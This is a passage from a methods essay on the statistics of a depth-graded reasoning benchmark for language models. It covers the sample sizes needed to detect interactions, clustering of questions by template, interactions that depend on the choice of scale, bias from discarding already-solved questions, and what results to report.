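| A 10-point difference between depths 1 and 8, averaged over names and lengths | 100 |
| A drop with depth that is 10 points larger for invented names, averaged over lengths | 390 |
| The same, but only 5 points larger | 1,570 |

The last two rows concern an interaction, where the effect of one property depends on another. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why interactions require such large samples. In a balanced design, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of an average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the test needs 4² = 16 times as many questions, which is the ratio of 1,570 to 100, apart from rounding. A benchmark with just enough questions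 to detect an average effect of depth therefore has little chance of showing that depth matters more for unfamiliar names.

Matching the versions reduces the number of chains a comparison needs. Some chains are harder than others in every version, and subtracting one version's result from another's removes that shared difficulty. If results on two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be for unrelated questions, and about 200 chains are enough to detect a 10-point difference between two cells. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing two models on one set of questions. In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference at a correlation of 0.5 takes 969 questions, but the calculation mistakenly cuts the variance by a third instead of a half. The corrected figure is about 730.

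Asking each question several times also reduces variance, but only the part that comes from randomness in a model's answers. In another of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

### Questions that share a template or a fact

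The benchmark has 6,400 prompts, made from 400 chains with 16 versions each, but the prompts aren't independent. If a model misreads "stands on", it may fail every version of the Thames chain and every other chain that uses the phrase, so a researcher learns little more from ten such failures than from one.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how drawing several problems from the same template affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half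 the time.

The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on questions that share a template. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. If the 400 questions in a cell came from 40 templates and had the same ρ, the design effect would be 7.7, and the 400 questions would be equivalent to about 52 independent ones. The interval would widen from 5 points either way to almost 14. If ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 210. Because ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, researchers should estimate it from a trial run or earlier results.

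Adding variants hardly helps when ρ is high. At 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2 percent, so writing new templates is better. In the chain benchmark, a template is a sequence of relations, such as city, country, capital, river, sea. Real chains will often share facts too, because many include the step from London to the Thames. Researchers should treat chains that share a fact as related, even if their templates differ.

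Miller handles related questions with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Another method is to resample whole groups to estimate uncertainty, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. Neither method works well with only a few groups. In Qiu's tests with ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates missed the true score 15 percent of the time.

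Related questions also cause problems when they are divided between the trial set, which is used for adjusting prompts, and the test set. Qiu first split GSM-Symbolic by template within each difficulty level, and found that 28 to 37 of the original questions behind the trial set also had versions in the test set at another level. The chain benchmark should therefore keep all 16 versions of a chain in the same set.

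### A steeper drop without harder steps

Suppose that per-step accuracy is 0.95 with real names and 0.80 with invented ones, at every depth. By the compounding law, accuracy between depths one and four falls from 95 to 81 percent with real names and from 80 to 41 percent with invented ones. The drop is almost three times as large for invented names even though no step became harder with depth, so a larger drop is not enough to conclude that depth makes unfamiliar steps harder.

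Whether the two drops look different depends on the scale.

| Scale | Change with real names | Change with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −14 | −39 |
| Log accuracy, ln a | −0.15 | −0.67 |
| Log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)) | −1.46 | −1.75 |
| ln(−ln a) | +1.39 | +1.39 |

Percentage points are the right scale for someone who wants to know how many more answers will be wrong. The natural log of accuracy is better for studying individual steps. It still falls more for invented names as depth increases, but dividing it by the depth gives the same value at both depths, −0.05 for real names and −0.22 for invented ones. On the log-odds scale of logistic regression, the two drops are close but unequal, so a large enough study would report an interaction between depth and familiarity even though per-step accuracy didn't change with depth.

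The changes are equal on the last scale because, under the compounding law, going from one step to four multiplies −ln a by four whatever the per-step accuracy. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if changing the scale makes it disappear, and they list a scale of this kind among the options for yes-or-no outcomes. They also warn against choosing a scale that is hard to interpret just to get a simpler result. The scale used here has a clear meaning, but only if the compounding law roughly holds.

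Psychologists have known about this problem since at least Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with invented results from a memory test. People who studied a list of words once go from remembering nearly all of it to almost none, while people who studied it five times lose much less. The first group seems to forget faster, but on a plausible scale of how much information is in memory, both groups lose the same amount.

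Equal drops in percentage points can be just as misleading. If accuracy with invented names fell from 80 to 66 percent, the drop would equal the 14-point drop for real names. But the fourth root of 0.66 is 0.90, so the implied per-step accuracy would have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, perhaps because of a shortcut in the longer chains.

Guessing also distorts these calculations. If a model guesses among four seas whenever it loses track of the chain, a true per-step accuracy of 0.80 appears as 0.85 at depth one and 0.88 at depth eight. Scores should therefore be corrected for guessing before per-step accuracy is calculated.

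Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that only interactions in which the lines cross survive every rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. If real names raised accuracy at depth one but lowered it at depth four, because of traps like Liverpool and the Irish Sea, no such rescaling could make the lines parallel.

### Keeping only the hard questions

Benchmark builders often discard questions that current models already solve, so that the test stays useful for longer. On a depth-graded benchmark, this can remove the effect of depth from the scores. Suppose an older model solves 90 percent of questions at depth one and 40 percent at depth eight, and a newer model solves all of those and half of the rest. On the full benchmark, the newer model scores 95 percent at depth one and 70 percent at depth eight. If the builders discard every question the older model solved, the newer model scores 50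 percent at both depths.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model, all questions | 95 | 70 |
| Newer model, questions the older model failed | 50 | 50 |
| Share of questions kept | 10 | 60 |

The newer model's accuracy falls by 25 points on the full set but doesn't fall on the filtered one. The filter kept only the most unusual tenth of the shallow questions, which are hard for reasons other than depth. Some may have wrong answers in the key. If 2 percent of questions at each depth have this fault and the older model fails all of them, they make up 20 percent of the remaining shallow questions but only 3 percent of the deep ones. The filter also changes the mix of depths. A set that began with equal numbers would end up with six deep questions for every shallow one, so any overall average would shift towards the deep questions.

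Milder filters have a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models reliably solve simple tasks, kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. With a single model, this rule would keep 4 percent of the questions that the model solves 99 percent of the time and 94 percent of those it solves half the time. The rule suits a search for unreliable behaviour, but the resulting scores don't describe simple questions in general.

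Screening has no such effect if all questions at a given depth are equally hard, because the model then fails by chance and will do as well as before on the remaining questions. The distortion depends on how much questions of the same depth differ in difficulty, which is rarely known beforehand. Discarding questions that no model can solve causes a similar problem at greater depths, where most of those questions are.

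A safer rule is to remove questions only for faults that a person or a solver can find without looking at models' scores. Researchers who need a harder test can increase the depth or the padding of every question, or publish the filtered questions alongside a random unfiltered sample from each depth.

### What to report

Published guidance already covers part of what readers need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, applies to automated tests in general. It advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately, to state uncertainty and reasoning effort, to keep full logs, and to read transcripts, especially of failed runs. For a depth-graded benchmark, a report should include:

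- **Accuracy at each depth**, separately for each kind of name and each length, with an interval. Miller suggests giving the number of groups beside the number of questions, which would show that 400 questions came from 40 templates. The report should also say whether the interval covers only these questions or others like them. NIST distinguishes the two and notes that models can differ significantly on a fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.
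- **Single-step accuracy** for every kind of link, in short and padded prompts. Without it, nobody can tell whether a low score at depth eight is more than eight ordinary chances of error.
- **Truncated runs** at each depth, with accuracy calculated both with and without them.
- **Answer bias**, meaning how often the model gives each possible answer. In the chain benchmark, a model that loses its way might name the best-known sea or the last one in the text. Either habit could look like partial success.
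- **Trace checks** on a random sample of correct answers as well as wrong ones. For the question about Cynthia Lennon, the check is whether the trace passes through all eight links or jumps straight to England.
- **The reasoning budget**: whether the model answered directly, its effort setting, and the limit on output tokens.
- **The mix of depths behind any average**, including how many questions the researchers removed at each depth. Qiu shows how much the mix can matter on MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 groups by subject and level. Scores on 12 groups drawn at random varied almost three times as much as scores on tests with a fixed mix.
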